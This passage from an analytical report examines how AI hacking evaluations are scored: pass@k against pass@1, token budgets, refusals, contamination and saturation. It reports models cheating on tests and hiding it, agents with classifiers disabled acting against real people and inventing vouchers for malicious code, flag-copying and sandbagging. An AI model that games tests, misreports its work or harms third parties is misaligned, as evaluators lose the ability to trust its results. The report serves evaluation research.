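| 2 | 12.5% | 95% | 80% |
| 4 | 25% | 99.9% | 97% |

If the true chance of success per attempt is 10%, the shortcut estimates pass@12 at 59% on average, but the true value is 72%. Pass@k rises steeply at low success rates and then flattens, so an unlucky run of attempts lowers the estimate by more than a lucky one raises it. This error is dangerous when a developer is arguing that a model is below a threshold, because it makes the model look less capable than it is.

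The bias shrinks as n grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts pass@10 at about 0.94 for 50 successes in 200 attempts. That is the shortcut's estimate, and the unbiased estimate is 0.948. Chen and colleagues ran 200 attempts per problem, which is practical when each attempt is a short piece of Python. An attempt at a serious hacking task can take hours, so evaluators typically run three to thirty.

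With few attempts per task, pass@k can depend heavily on one lucky run. In a suite of 40 tasks with 16 attempts each, a single success on a task the model otherwise always fails adds 1.9 points to pass@12 and less than 0.2 points to pass@1.

### Why one measure doesn't determine the other

Two models can both have a pass@1 of 10% but differ widely in pass@12. If one model has a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt, its pass@12 is 72%. If the other always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, its pass@12 is still 10%, because it gets the same result every time it attempts a given task.

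If a model's pass@1 is m, its pass@k lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k. It equals m when the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, and 1 − (1 − m)^k when all tasks are equally hard for the model. Real suites fall in between. Chen and colleagues tested Codex on 164 programming problems they had written, and it solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts per problem would have been enough to solve 97%. But Codex's chance of success per attempt was 90% on one of the problems printed in the paper, 17% on another and 0.5% on a third.

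The same reasoning gives a range for pass@1 when only pass@k is known. Axios reported in 2025 that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. If both scores were pass@12, GPT-5's pass@1 could have been anywhere from 2.6% to 27%, and the later model's from 11% to 76%. These ranges overlap, so the pass@12 scores alone wouldn't rule out that the later model was worse at single attempts, though that is very unlikely.

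The best sampling temperature also differs between pass@1 and pass@k. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the highest pass@1 and 0.8 the highest pass@100. A higher temperature makes the average attempt worse but the attempts more varied, and only one has to work for pass@k. An evaluator who tunes a model for single attempts will therefore tend to underestimate what it can do in a hundred attempts.

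### How developers count

In its system cards before Astra's, OpenAI scored three cyber tests in three different ways. It ran each capture-the-flag challenge 16 times and reported pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one complete attempt). It reported pass@1 for CVE-Bench and pass@16 for its cyber ranges, where one completed attack in 16 attempts was enough. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt on every task would have scored 72% on the capture-the-flag challenges, 10% on CVE-Bench and 81% on the cyber ranges.

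"Best set" could mean at least two things. OpenAI may have run 16 attempts under each of several set-ups, with different prompts or tools, and reported the set-up that did best. Or it may have taken the best 12 of the 16 attempts at each task. Any task solved even once would then count as solved, so the measure would be the same as pass@16. For a model with a 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt, that would raise the score from 72% to 81%. The first reading seems likelier, because I would not expect a developer that took the best 12 of 16 attempts to report the result as pass@12.

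Choosing the best set-up is reasonable, since an attacker would do the same, but it also favours lucky scores. If a model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 20 tasks, and makes 16 attempts at each, the randomness of the attempts alone gives pass@12 a standard error of about 8 points. If three set-ups are equally good, the highest of their three scores will be almost 7 points too high on average. This error is on the cautious side when the claim is that a model is below a threshold. It is a bigger problem for comparisons over time, because a developer who tries three set-ups on one model and six on the next will see some improvement even if the models are equally capable.

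ExploitBench, the suite of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, uses a more generous count than ordinary pass@k. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) divide the work of building an exploit into 16 capabilities, from the lowest, running the faulty code at all, to the highest, arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. When OpenAI scores five attempts, a flaw earns full credit if any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution. Otherwise, its score is the number of different capabilities demonstrated across the five attempts, divided by 16.

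This pooling can give a model a higher score than any of its attempts reached. If one attempt demonstrates capabilities 1 to 6 and another demonstrates 1 to 4 plus 7 and 8, the model scores 8 out of 16 on that flaw, though the better attempt demonstrated only 6. Lee and Brumley pool results similarly over three attempts, which they say suits their question of whether a model can demonstrate a capability at all within a fixed number of steps.

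Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws (44%) in at least one of three attempts. For the median flaw among those 18, it succeeded in two of the three attempts. If it had succeeded at that rate on all 18, its pass@1 across the 41 flaws would be about 29%.

Scores like these are comparable only if they use the same number of attempts. Lee and Brumley had five attempts per flaw for the Anthropic models and three for the others, so they used only three of the five in their main results. Anthropic also ran three attempts in its *exploit evals*. OpenAI's five-attempt scores are therefore not directly comparable with either. The difference hardly matters for Astra, because it scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, but it could matter for weaker models.

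For SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering suite, OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4. At pass@4, Astra solves 99.2% of the 262 programs and GPT-5.6 Sol solves 68.7%. By the same backwards reasoning as before, Astra's pass@1 is between 70% and 99% and Sol's is between 25% and 69%, so Astra is ahead on either measure. OpenAI's description of pass@4 as the highest accuracy that any of four trials achieved is slightly ambiguous. Normally it would mean taking the best of four results for each program. Read literally, it could also mean the best of four complete runs through the suite, in which case Astra solved nearly everything in a single run.

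Secondary accounts disagree about Claude Opus 4.6's result on Cybench, a suite of 40 competition challenges. Some report a perfect pass@1, while AI World reports about 100% at pass@30. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives both measures. On the 37 challenges that Anthropic ran, Opus 4.6 averaged 93% at pass@1 and reached about 100% at pass@30. The summary near the front of the card gives only the higher figure, next to a pass@1 score of 66% on another suite, CyberGym.

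Anthropic originally reported a pass@1 of 93% for Opus 4.6 on Cybench. In its later system card for Mythos Preview, it published new results for older models on a slightly smaller set of 35 challenges and corrected the Opus 4.6 figure to 100%. Anthropic had found that its grading software had marked successful attempts as failures.

The correction shows that grading errors affect the two measures differently. Missed successes lower pass@1 directly but barely affect pass@30, because a task needs only one recognised success to count as solved. False successes mainly affect pass@30. If a grader wrongly passes one failed attempt in a hundred, pass@1 rises by at most one percentage point, but an impossible task has a 26% chance of counting as solved within 30 attempts.

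| Test | Attempts per task | Reported measure |
|---|---|---|
| Older capture-the-flag tests, OpenAI | 16 | pass@12, best set |
| SRE-Bench, OpenAI | 4 | pass@1 and pass@4 |
| ExploitBench, OpenAI | 5 | Pooled capabilities, full credit for one complete success |
| ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley | 3 | Pooled capabilities |
| Cybench, Opus 4.6, Anthropic | 30 | pass@1 and pass@30 |
| Cybench, Mythos Preview, Anthropic | 10 | pass@1 |

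Evaluators could avoid most of this confusion by publishing the number of attempts and successes for each task. Readers could then calculate pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts.

### Two readings of Astra's result on long attacks

Astra solved nine of ten CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once and had an average success rate of 59% across the same attempts. Each scenario requires a model to plan an attack, carry it out and recover from its own mistakes, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

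The nine scenarios Astra solved are the better guide to what it could ever do. It failed to solve only one, and might solve that too with more attempts. If the concern is an attacker who starts the model once and leaves it alone, the 59% is more relevant, since it means about four attempts in ten failed.

The tenth scenario contributed nothing to the average, so Astra's success rate on the other nine averaged about 66%. Astra could have succeeded at close to that rate on each of the nine, or it could have solved five every time and the other four about 22% of the time. Defending against a model would be quite different in these two cases, and only results for each scenario would show which pattern is correct.

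The gap between the models also depends on the measure. Sol solved six scenarios at least once and Astra solved 1.5 times as many, but Astra's average success rate was 2.2 times Sol's 27%. Counting scenarios solved at least once tends to shrink the differences between strong models, because both get the same credit for a task that one solves reliably and the other rarely.

A model can solve a challenge at least once and still have a low success rate. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges in Irregular's suite of shorter challenges at least once. Its average success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% in evasion, which involves getting past a defender's security tools. Both unsolved challenges must therefore be evasion ones. Sol, the older model, averaged 51% in evasion, so Astra was hardly better at the skill that matters most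 once an attacker is inside a guarded network.

### Which measure suits a threshold

The main argument for pass@k is that attackers can try again. A criminal who wants a working browser exploit can download the browser, run the model against it a hundred times and keep the one attempt that works, losing only the computing time used by the 99 failures.

Mythos Preview's attempts at ExploitBench cost an average of $204 each, according to Lee and Brumley, and Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of this kind against a given version of its engine. At those prices, an attempt breaks even on average if it has about a 2% chance of success, yet a model with a pass@1 of 2% would look harmless on most charts.

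OpenAI accepts this reasoning when it tests its own defences. In its evaluation of multi-turn attempts to talk Astra into harmful assistance, the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it resists all n. A defence that holds 99% of the time against a single attempt would survive 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time. Attackers who keep trying to get past a model's safeguards would presumably also keep trying when they use the model to hack.

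Against this, many real attacks don't allow free retries. A failed login or a crashed server may alert the defenders, who can block the attacker and fix the flaw. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, alerts the defenders and ends the attack with probability d, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance of eventual success is then

p / (p + d)

If p is 10% and there is no risk of detection, an attacker who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually. If d is also 10%, the chance of success is 50% even with unlimited attempts, and if d is 50%, it is 17%. When every failure alerts the defenders, d equals 1 − p and the formula gives p, which is pass@1. Pass@1 and pass@k with a very large k are therefore the two ends of a scale, and the right point on it depends on how likely defenders are to notice failures.

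The chance of success also depends on whether the attacker can retry a single step or has to start the whole attack again. A ten-step attack with a 90% chance at each step succeeds 35% of the time. A second try at every step raises that to 90%. Models that act on their own often retry steps within one attempt, so a pass@1 score on a long task already reflects some retries.

Pass@k also requires that someone can tell which attempt worked. Chen and colleagues describe it as choosing the best of k samples with help from an oracle that knows the tests. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with a single random attempt, and at least one of 100 samples was correct on 77.5%. When they instead chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, without running the tests, it was correct on 44.5%, so most of the benefit of 100 attempts was lost.

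A short script can often check whether an exploit worked, for example by testing whether it opened a command line on the target. This matters for OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires the model to find and build exploits without human help. A person who had to sort through a hundred candidate exploits would be helping. Other results are harder to check. If a model reports a hundred suspected flaws and only one is real, most of the work remains to be done. An intruder may also never learn whether it went undetected.

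Anthropic made similar distinctions for Opus 4.6. It judged that even a moderate success rate on web attacks could give real help, because attackers can test them locally and failures have few consequences. Real servers resist repeated intrusion attempts, so it considered consistent success on that type of challenge a likely minimum for meaningful assistance. For its network challenges, it noted that success in one of many attempts could help experts but might not help novices, who need the model to do everything.

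For OpenAI's threshold, pass@k with a large k fits the condition about developing zero-day exploits, because an attacker can try many times privately on copies of the software. The condition about attacking hardened targets calls for something closer to pass@1, with an estimate of how many failed attempts the defenders would notice.

Pass@k is never lower than pass@1, so a low pass@k means that both are low, and a high pass@1 means that both are high. A developer who wants to show that a model is below a threshold should therefore report pass@k, with k as large as the number of attempts a serious attacker could make. A low pass@1 is not enough, because pass@k could still be high. For example, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 turned Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. If there had been 300 attempts, all at one task, a random sample of 100 of them would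 have included at least one success 56% of the time.

### Extrapolating to many attempts

A well-funded attacker could make thousands of attempts, but the unbiased estimator of pass@k works only when k is no larger than the number of attempts the evaluators ran. Estimating pass@k beyond that number requires an assumption about how the additional attempts would turn out.

The crudest way to estimate pass@k is to put the suite's average success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which treats all tasks as equally hard. The result is usually too high. For a model that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, this method predicts a pass@100 of almost 100%, but the true value is 10%.

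Applying the formula to each task separately has the opposite problem. A task with no successes in 16 attempts gets an estimated success rate of zero, so its predicted pass@k is zero for every k. The predicted curve therefore levels off at the share of tasks the model has already solved at least once.

A better method fits a distribution to the model's chances of success across tasks. This is commonly a beta distribution, which can describe anything from equally hard tasks to a mix of certain successes and impossible tasks. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly in proportion to k^(−a), where a depends on how many very hard tasks there are. If a is 1, doubling the attempts halves the unsolved share, but if a is 0.25, halving it takes 16 times as many attempts. This share falls much more slowly than the chance that any single task remains unsolved, which falls exponentially,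 because the easy tasks are soon solved and the hard ones remain.

The value of *a* depends on tasks with success rates too low to measure. Suppose a model reliably solves 24 tasks in a suite of 40 and fails all 16 attempts at each of the other 16 tasks. Those tasks may be impossible for it, or it may have a one in 1,000 chance of solving each of them on each attempt, in which case the evaluators would still see no successes 77% of the time. Its pass@1,000 would be 60% in the first case and about 85% in the second, and the test gives almost no reason to prefer either explanation.

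The ExploitBench results suggest that Mythos Preview was good at exploiting some flaws and poor or hopeless at exploiting others. If it had a 10% chance per attempt on every flaw, nine in ten of the flaws it exploited would have had only one successful attempt out of three. The actual median was two. A few more attempts would therefore probably have added fewer new successes than the equal-difficulty formula predicts, but three attempts per flaw are too few to show what would happen after a thousand.

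Extrapolation also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but a model may keep making the same mistake. When Anthropic tested models on a set of Firefox flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after the testers removed the two most exploitable ones. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that the model had kept choosing those two and failing to exploit them, and explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone. Rerunning the original test would have missed this ability. A human attacker would notice the pattern and change the instructions, so the success rate could rise from one attempt to the next in a way no fitted curve predicts.

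Partial credit can help when a model has no complete successes. A model that repeatedly gets to the last few steps of an exploit is more likely to succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts than a model that never triggers the flaw, even though both score zero on pass@1. Lee and Brumley's 16 capabilities provide this kind of evidence, but it is indirect because the model may be unable to do the last step.

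It is rarely practical to show directly that many attempts would all fail. Opus 4.6 left two of Anthropic's seven server-exploitation challenges unsolved after 30 attempts at each. At 95% confidence, thirty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5%, and at that rate another 30 attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. To show with the same confidence that 1,000 attempts at one task would have less than a 10% chance of producing even one success, evaluators would need about 28,000 failures in a row, which would cost nearly $6 million at $204 an attempt.

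## Budgets, refusals and leaked solutions

A model can score far too low if the evaluators stop each attempt too early or the model refuses to hack, and too high if it has already seen the solutions. These errors are systematic, so adding more tasks and attempts doesn't correct them.

### Attempts that end too early

Evaluators limit each attempt, usually by cost, time, steps or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows 2.5 million tokens per task on its narrow suite of self-contained hacking tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this low cap keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do. On its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably keep improving with more.

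AISI summarises results on the narrow suite as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, at 80% success, the best models have a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, and when the same models get 50 million, it is 14 hours.

The cap matters so much because it affects the longest tasks most. AISI found that the fewest tokens any model used to solve a task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long task takes millions. The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

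AISI and Irregular also found that success rates rise by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubles. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a capability threshold. That would be a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. If that rate held, the same model would reach about 35% at 100 million tokens and 53% at a billion.

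The trend has to flatten eventually, because no score can exceed 100%, but it may not flatten until well beyond the budgets evaluators normally use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, analysed ten models' results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

Small token budgets used to lower scores less than they do now. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two unnamed models gained almost nothing when their budget rose from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens. According to AISI and Irregular, the change began with models released since November 2025, which can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. An evaluator who keeps a limit that was adequate in early 2025 will therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

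Kassianik and colleagues measured the effect of a cost limit on Cybench scores. They let models spend up to $2.10 per attempt, then rescored the same attempts, counting any that cost more than $0.80 as failures.

| Model | Score at $0.80 | Score at $2.10 | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 points (0.0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 points (4.3 to 17.1) |
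| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 points (10.3 to 29.1) |

The lower limit hardly changed the score of GPT-5.5, which solves most challenges using little of its budget, but it doubled that model's lead over DeepSeek v4 Flash from 7.7 to 15.4 points. DeepSeek v4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 clearly lost more, since even the low ends of their intervals are 4.3 and 10.3 points, respectively.

The same rescoring had no effect on a fourth model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, because its original attempts already had a limit of $0.75, below the $0.80 limit used in the rescoring. This doesn't show that $0.75 was enough, since no attempt had a larger budget.

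The obvious remedy is to spend more, and single attempts are still fairly cheap. AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, although the total adds up over many tasks with several attempts each. Irregular suggests choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. As the budget grows, this figure falls at first because more attempts have time to succeed, then rises because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good choice for testing economically, but it is less suitable for judging a threshold, because an attacker who needs only one working exploit may be willing to pay well above that minimum.

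Evaluators should at least publish the budget. *CT0* (2026) argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget reflects the budget as much as the model. It tests a security model with one attempt per task, at most five steps and no extended thinking, so its scores can't sensibly be compared with those in the table.

### The software around the model

A model needs agent software to pass its commands to tools and return the results. AISI uses a simple version of this software on its narrow suite, and says that this also lowers scores.

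A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, far less than an attempt of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore used software that replaces the earlier part of an attempt with a summary whenever the text gets too long. Without something like this, a model might lose track of its work long before it reached the token limit, and the evaluators might conclude that a larger budget doesn't help.

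Technical faults also lower scores. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 test transcripts and found problems with tools as well as refusals. In the Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues, six of MiniMax M3's 117 attempts ended because of errors in the connection to the model. Counting these as failures may have lowered its score by up to five points.

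No general figure exists for how much a model's score would rise with better software. When AISI and Irregular studied larger budgets, they could not separate the software's contribution from the model's. Evaluators can at least try several set-ups and read the transcripts of failed attempts, since a failure caused by a broken tool is not evidence that the model lacks the skill.

### Refusals and disabled safeguards

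Developers train their models to refuse harmful hacking requests, and often add classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous activity. Evaluators who test the public version of a model therefore measure its willingness along with its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% when Kassianik and colleagues first ran it on Cybench. It refused 106 of 117 attempts and solved the other 11. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 and scored zero.

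One remedy is to count every refusal as a success, which gives a cautious upper bound. OpenAI does this in its biology tests. On one of them, Astra's raw score was 63% and its adjusted score was 90%. The indicative threshold was 80%, so counting refusals as successes moved Astra from below the threshold to above it.

The table applies the same adjustment to the GPT-5.6 models on Cybench. The last column shows later runs by Kassianik and colleagues, after their account passed the first level of OpenAI's verification.

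| Model | Refusals count as failures | Refusals count as successes | Later runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 100% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 88.0% | 72.6% |

The two ways of counting give such different scores for Sol that the first test provided almost no information about its ability. The later runs are not a controlled comparison, because the dates had changed and OpenAI's own systems may have too. Luna even did worse after verification. Still, Sol's 78-point increase is hard to explain without the refusals.

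Testing a model that doesn't refuse is better, because a capability threshold describes what a model could do, and an attacker might talk the model out of refusing, evade the filters or steal the model. An inability argument in particular has to hold with every safeguard removed. For this reason, AISI tests models with the developers' classifiers switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. Developers can also train a "helpful-only" version, which almost never refuses, but this training doesn't always raise scores. On one of OpenAI's protein-prediction tests, the helpful-only Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher figure.

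Testing without safeguards can be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with open internet access and classifiers disabled. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, and one tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing people to vouch for the code. AISI found no evidence that this caused harm. It is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls to its ranges. These changes are necessary, but they may introduce a new error by making scores understate a model's capability, because human attackers have internet access.

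A model could also lower its score by sandbagging, which evaluators may be unable to detect reliably.

### Solutions in the training data

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the suite of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspected that the result was inflated. A model's training data may include the flaws used in a test, or detailed discussions of them, which is known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw, then recalled a different known vulnerability and succeeded with that one.

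This kind of recall would help an attacker against a target with outdated software. It is much weaker evidence that a model can find and exploit flaws nobody knows about, as one condition for OpenAI's Critical threshold requires.

To check, OpenAI built an internal replacement from 20 high-severity vulnerabilities in the same engine. Their disclosure dates ran from June to August 2026, after the period that Astra's training data covers. On these, Astra still took full control of the target far more often than Sol did, and used far fewer output tokens. It also found two zero-days along the way and used them in an exploit. (OpenAI gave Astra the access it offers through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders, so the results don't describe the default product.)

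The replacement set makes it very unlikely that Astra's lead over Sol was mostly memorization. It can't show how inflated the original 100% score was, because the new flaws may be harder or easier than the old ones. With only 20 flaws, its scores are also imprecise. A model that exploited half of them would have a 95% Wilson interval of 30% to 70%. The set will also become less useful over time, because later models' training data may include these flaws.

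Tests stay useful longer when their material is private. SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering suite, uses programs that had never been public. Irregular reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that it keeps its tasks private and designs them not to overlap with public challenge sets.

Researchers disagree about how much contamination raises scores on older capture-the-flag challenges. For *CTFusion* (2026), Lee, Bae and Yun entered three models, all from 2025 or earlier, in five live competitions before anyone had published solutions. The models solved 6.3% of the live challenges but 14.4% of those in NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from 2017 to 2023. The live challenges may have been harder, so Lee and colleagues also told two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the public challenges. The number they solved fell from 49 of 360 to 35. Chance could explain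 a drop of that size if the two sets of results were independent samples. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary expertise.

*AICrypto* (2025) found no evidence that having solutions online raised models' scores. Models tended to do worse on 85 cryptography challenges with official solutions online than on 65 without. This doesn't rule out an effect, because organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to their harder challenges.

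A more direct check is to take away what a model would need to solve the task honestly. Kassianik and colleagues did this with BOTS v1, a public test in which models investigate a simulated attack by searching security logs. Without the logs or any other tools, GPT-5.5 still earned 55% of the points, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50%, and GPT-5.6 Luna earned 13%. Models may be able to guess some answers from the questions, but the differences between their scores suggest that some models remembered many of the answers. BOTS v1 tests defence, and the same check would be worth running on hacking suites.

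### Solutions found during the test

A model with internet access can also look up the answer while it works. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent a web search tool, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, or 62 more solves across three models and 180 challenges. The logs contained 71 cases in which the agent cheated using published material, including 63 in which it copied the flag. If most of those cases led to separate solves, they could account for the whole improvement.

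Cheating seems to have been rarer in the US government's tests. In 2025, CAISI, an AI testing centre within NIST, used an automated tool to search its old transcripts for cheating and had people check the successful cases. Models had found solutions online in 0.3% of Cybench attempts. In CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, 4.8% of attempts succeeded through a shortcut, typically by overwhelming the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

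Those percentages are lower bounds, because the search tool may have missed some cases. They are also shares of all attempts, not just successful ones. If a model's score on the internal CVE-Bench were 20%, shortcuts in 4.8% of attempts would account for almost a quarter of its successes.

By 2026, models routinely tried to take shortcuts in tests. Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. The models did not reliably admit it afterwards, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes, and it knows of no successful cheating in those results. But reviewers can find only the shortcuts they recognise, and AISI expects detection to get harder.

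Evaluators can also make shortcuts harder to use. OpenAI runs a version of ExploitGym that keeps the test environment offline and uses an automated judge to check that the model exploited the intended flaw. Astra's success with a flaw it had recalled would not have counted under that check.

### Why the errors don't cancel

With errors in both directions, it is tempting to hope that the score comes out about right. It might, but only by coincidence.

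Suppose a suite has 20 old, published challenges and 20 long, unpublished ones, and a model can solve half of each without leaked solutions and with enough tokens. Leaked solutions let it solve 15 of the old challenges, and a tight token limit lets it finish only 5 of the long ones. The errors cancel, so its total of 20 out of 40 is correct. But its score on the long challenges, which most resemble the tasks a capability threshold describes, is 25% instead of 50%.

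If the evaluators then discover the leak and remove the five undeserved successes, the score falls to 15 out of 40, which is further from the true score than before. They would also have to correct the budget to improve the estimate.

Even if the errors cancelled for one model, they probably would not for the next. The lower cost limit reduced Claude Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.6, and the losses among models that refused on Cybench ranged from a few points to the entire score. Newer models gain more from large budgets and are often better at finding answers online, so both errors can grow from one generation to the next, at different rates.

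When a developer claims that a model is below a threshold, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, so it would be reasonable to require more evidence to lower a score than to raise it. A developer who suspects contamination should have to test the model on fresh tasks, as OpenAI did, before discounting the result.

### Comparing models over time or judging a threshold

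The best token budget depends on the purpose. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap to measure progress. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often on the narrow suite that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. At 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

But a fixed budget also distorts the trend. Newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so a low cap hides more of their ability. For models released over the year before AISI's later analysis, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so each doubling took about five-eighths as long. A token limit also doesn't keep an attacker's costs constant, because the price of a token tends to fall.

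The largest practical budget is more relevant to a capability threshold, because the threshold concerns what the model could do. Using it makes comparisons harder, because two developers may choose very different maximums, and one developer may raise its own between releases. A higher score could then come from a better model, a larger budget or both.

Evaluators can avoid much of this conflict by running each attempt with a large budget and recording how many tokens the model had used when it solved the task. They can then work out the score at every smaller budget from the same attempts. This is fair if the model doesn't know its budget, because a model that expects to run out soon might work differently. Kassianik and colleagues used this method with cost, and their agents didn't know their budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of score against budget and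 comparing generations of models over the same wide range of budgets.

METR (2026) suggests that a single figure is fine if the budget was reasonable and the score barely changes with spending, but that the measure has to take spending into account if the score rises steeply with it.

In most hacking tests, scores have kept rising as the budget grows. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released up to February 2026, found that performance on two cyber ranges rose with the budget and never levelled off. A score from a curve that is still rising is only a lower bound on the model's capability. A developer who uses such a score to argue that a model is below a threshold would need to show that the budget was larger than any plausible attacker would spend. AISI is trying to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs,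 which would help.

Even when a curve levels off, it is evidence of inability only if the score is low and the evaluators have good reason to think that the model's ability, not the agent software or a refusal, kept it low. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, both stopped improving within 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the attack.

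## Tests that have become too easy, and tests nobody passes

A model's score can stop rising because the model has reached the limit of its ability, or because it already solves nearly everything in the test. Evaluators call a test saturated when scores are so close to the highest achievable score that the test no longer distinguishes between models. A test on which every model scores zero doesn't distinguish between them either.

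### Where a score carries the most information

The usual way to relate a score to an ability is a logistic curve. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty b, measured on the same scale, the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A model's chance p of solving a task is 50% when its ability θ equals the task's difficulty b. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − b), so a given gain in ability always multiplies the odds by the same factor. The chance itself rises fastest at 50% and barely changes near 0% or 100%. Its rate of increase per unit of ability is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.048 at 95% and 0.01 at 99%.

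Suppose a suite has 40 equally hard tasks, each model tries each task once, and a new model has three times an old model's odds of success.

| Old model's success rate | New model's success rate | Expected solves out of 40 | Chance that the new model doesn't score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 5% | 0.7 and 2 | 31% |
| 50% | 75% | 20 and 30 | 1% |
| 95% | 98.3% | 38 and 39.3 | 31% |

The gain in ability is the same in every row. In the middle row, it adds ten solved tasks, and the better model almost always scores higher. In the first and last rows, it adds 1.3, and the better model ties with the weaker one or scores below it nearly a third of the time.

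Scores near 0% or 100% also vary less by chance, but not enough to make up for the flatter curve. Dividing the standard error of the score by the slope of the curve gives the standard error of the ability estimate, 1/√(n × p(1 − p)). Statisticians call n × p(1 − p) the information in the test. If a model solves 95% of tasks, evaluators need about five times as many tasks to estimate its ability as precisely as that of a model that solves half. If it solves 99%, they need about 25 times as many.

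A score of 50% can also carry very little information. If a model always solves the 20 easiest tasks in a suite and never solves the other 20, it could get much better or worse without its score changing. Information comes from tasks the model solves some of the time. Spreading tasks over a wide range of difficulty keeps a suite useful for longer, but leaves fewer tasks near any one model's ability.

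### Cybench from 2024 to 2026

Cybench went from very hard to too easy in 20 months, although Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) intended it to stay relevant for years. They took its 40 challenges from competitions held between 2022 and 2024 and measured each one's difficulty by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In August 2024 they reported results for eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without hints, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, though most attempts at the quicker ones succeeded.

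The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four weaker models, including Code World Model, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Code World Model solved 25% of the challenges at pass@10, and the others solved between 17% and 27%. The report presents these low scores as a sign of the limits of frontier models in general, but Anthropic's results from the same year contradict that interpretation.

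*Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the corrected pass@1 scores on Cybench from the card's chart. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had also scored 100%, solving all 35 challenges it was given in each of ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench no longer gave enough information about its best models, and began to consider whether to keep reporting capture-the-flag results at all.

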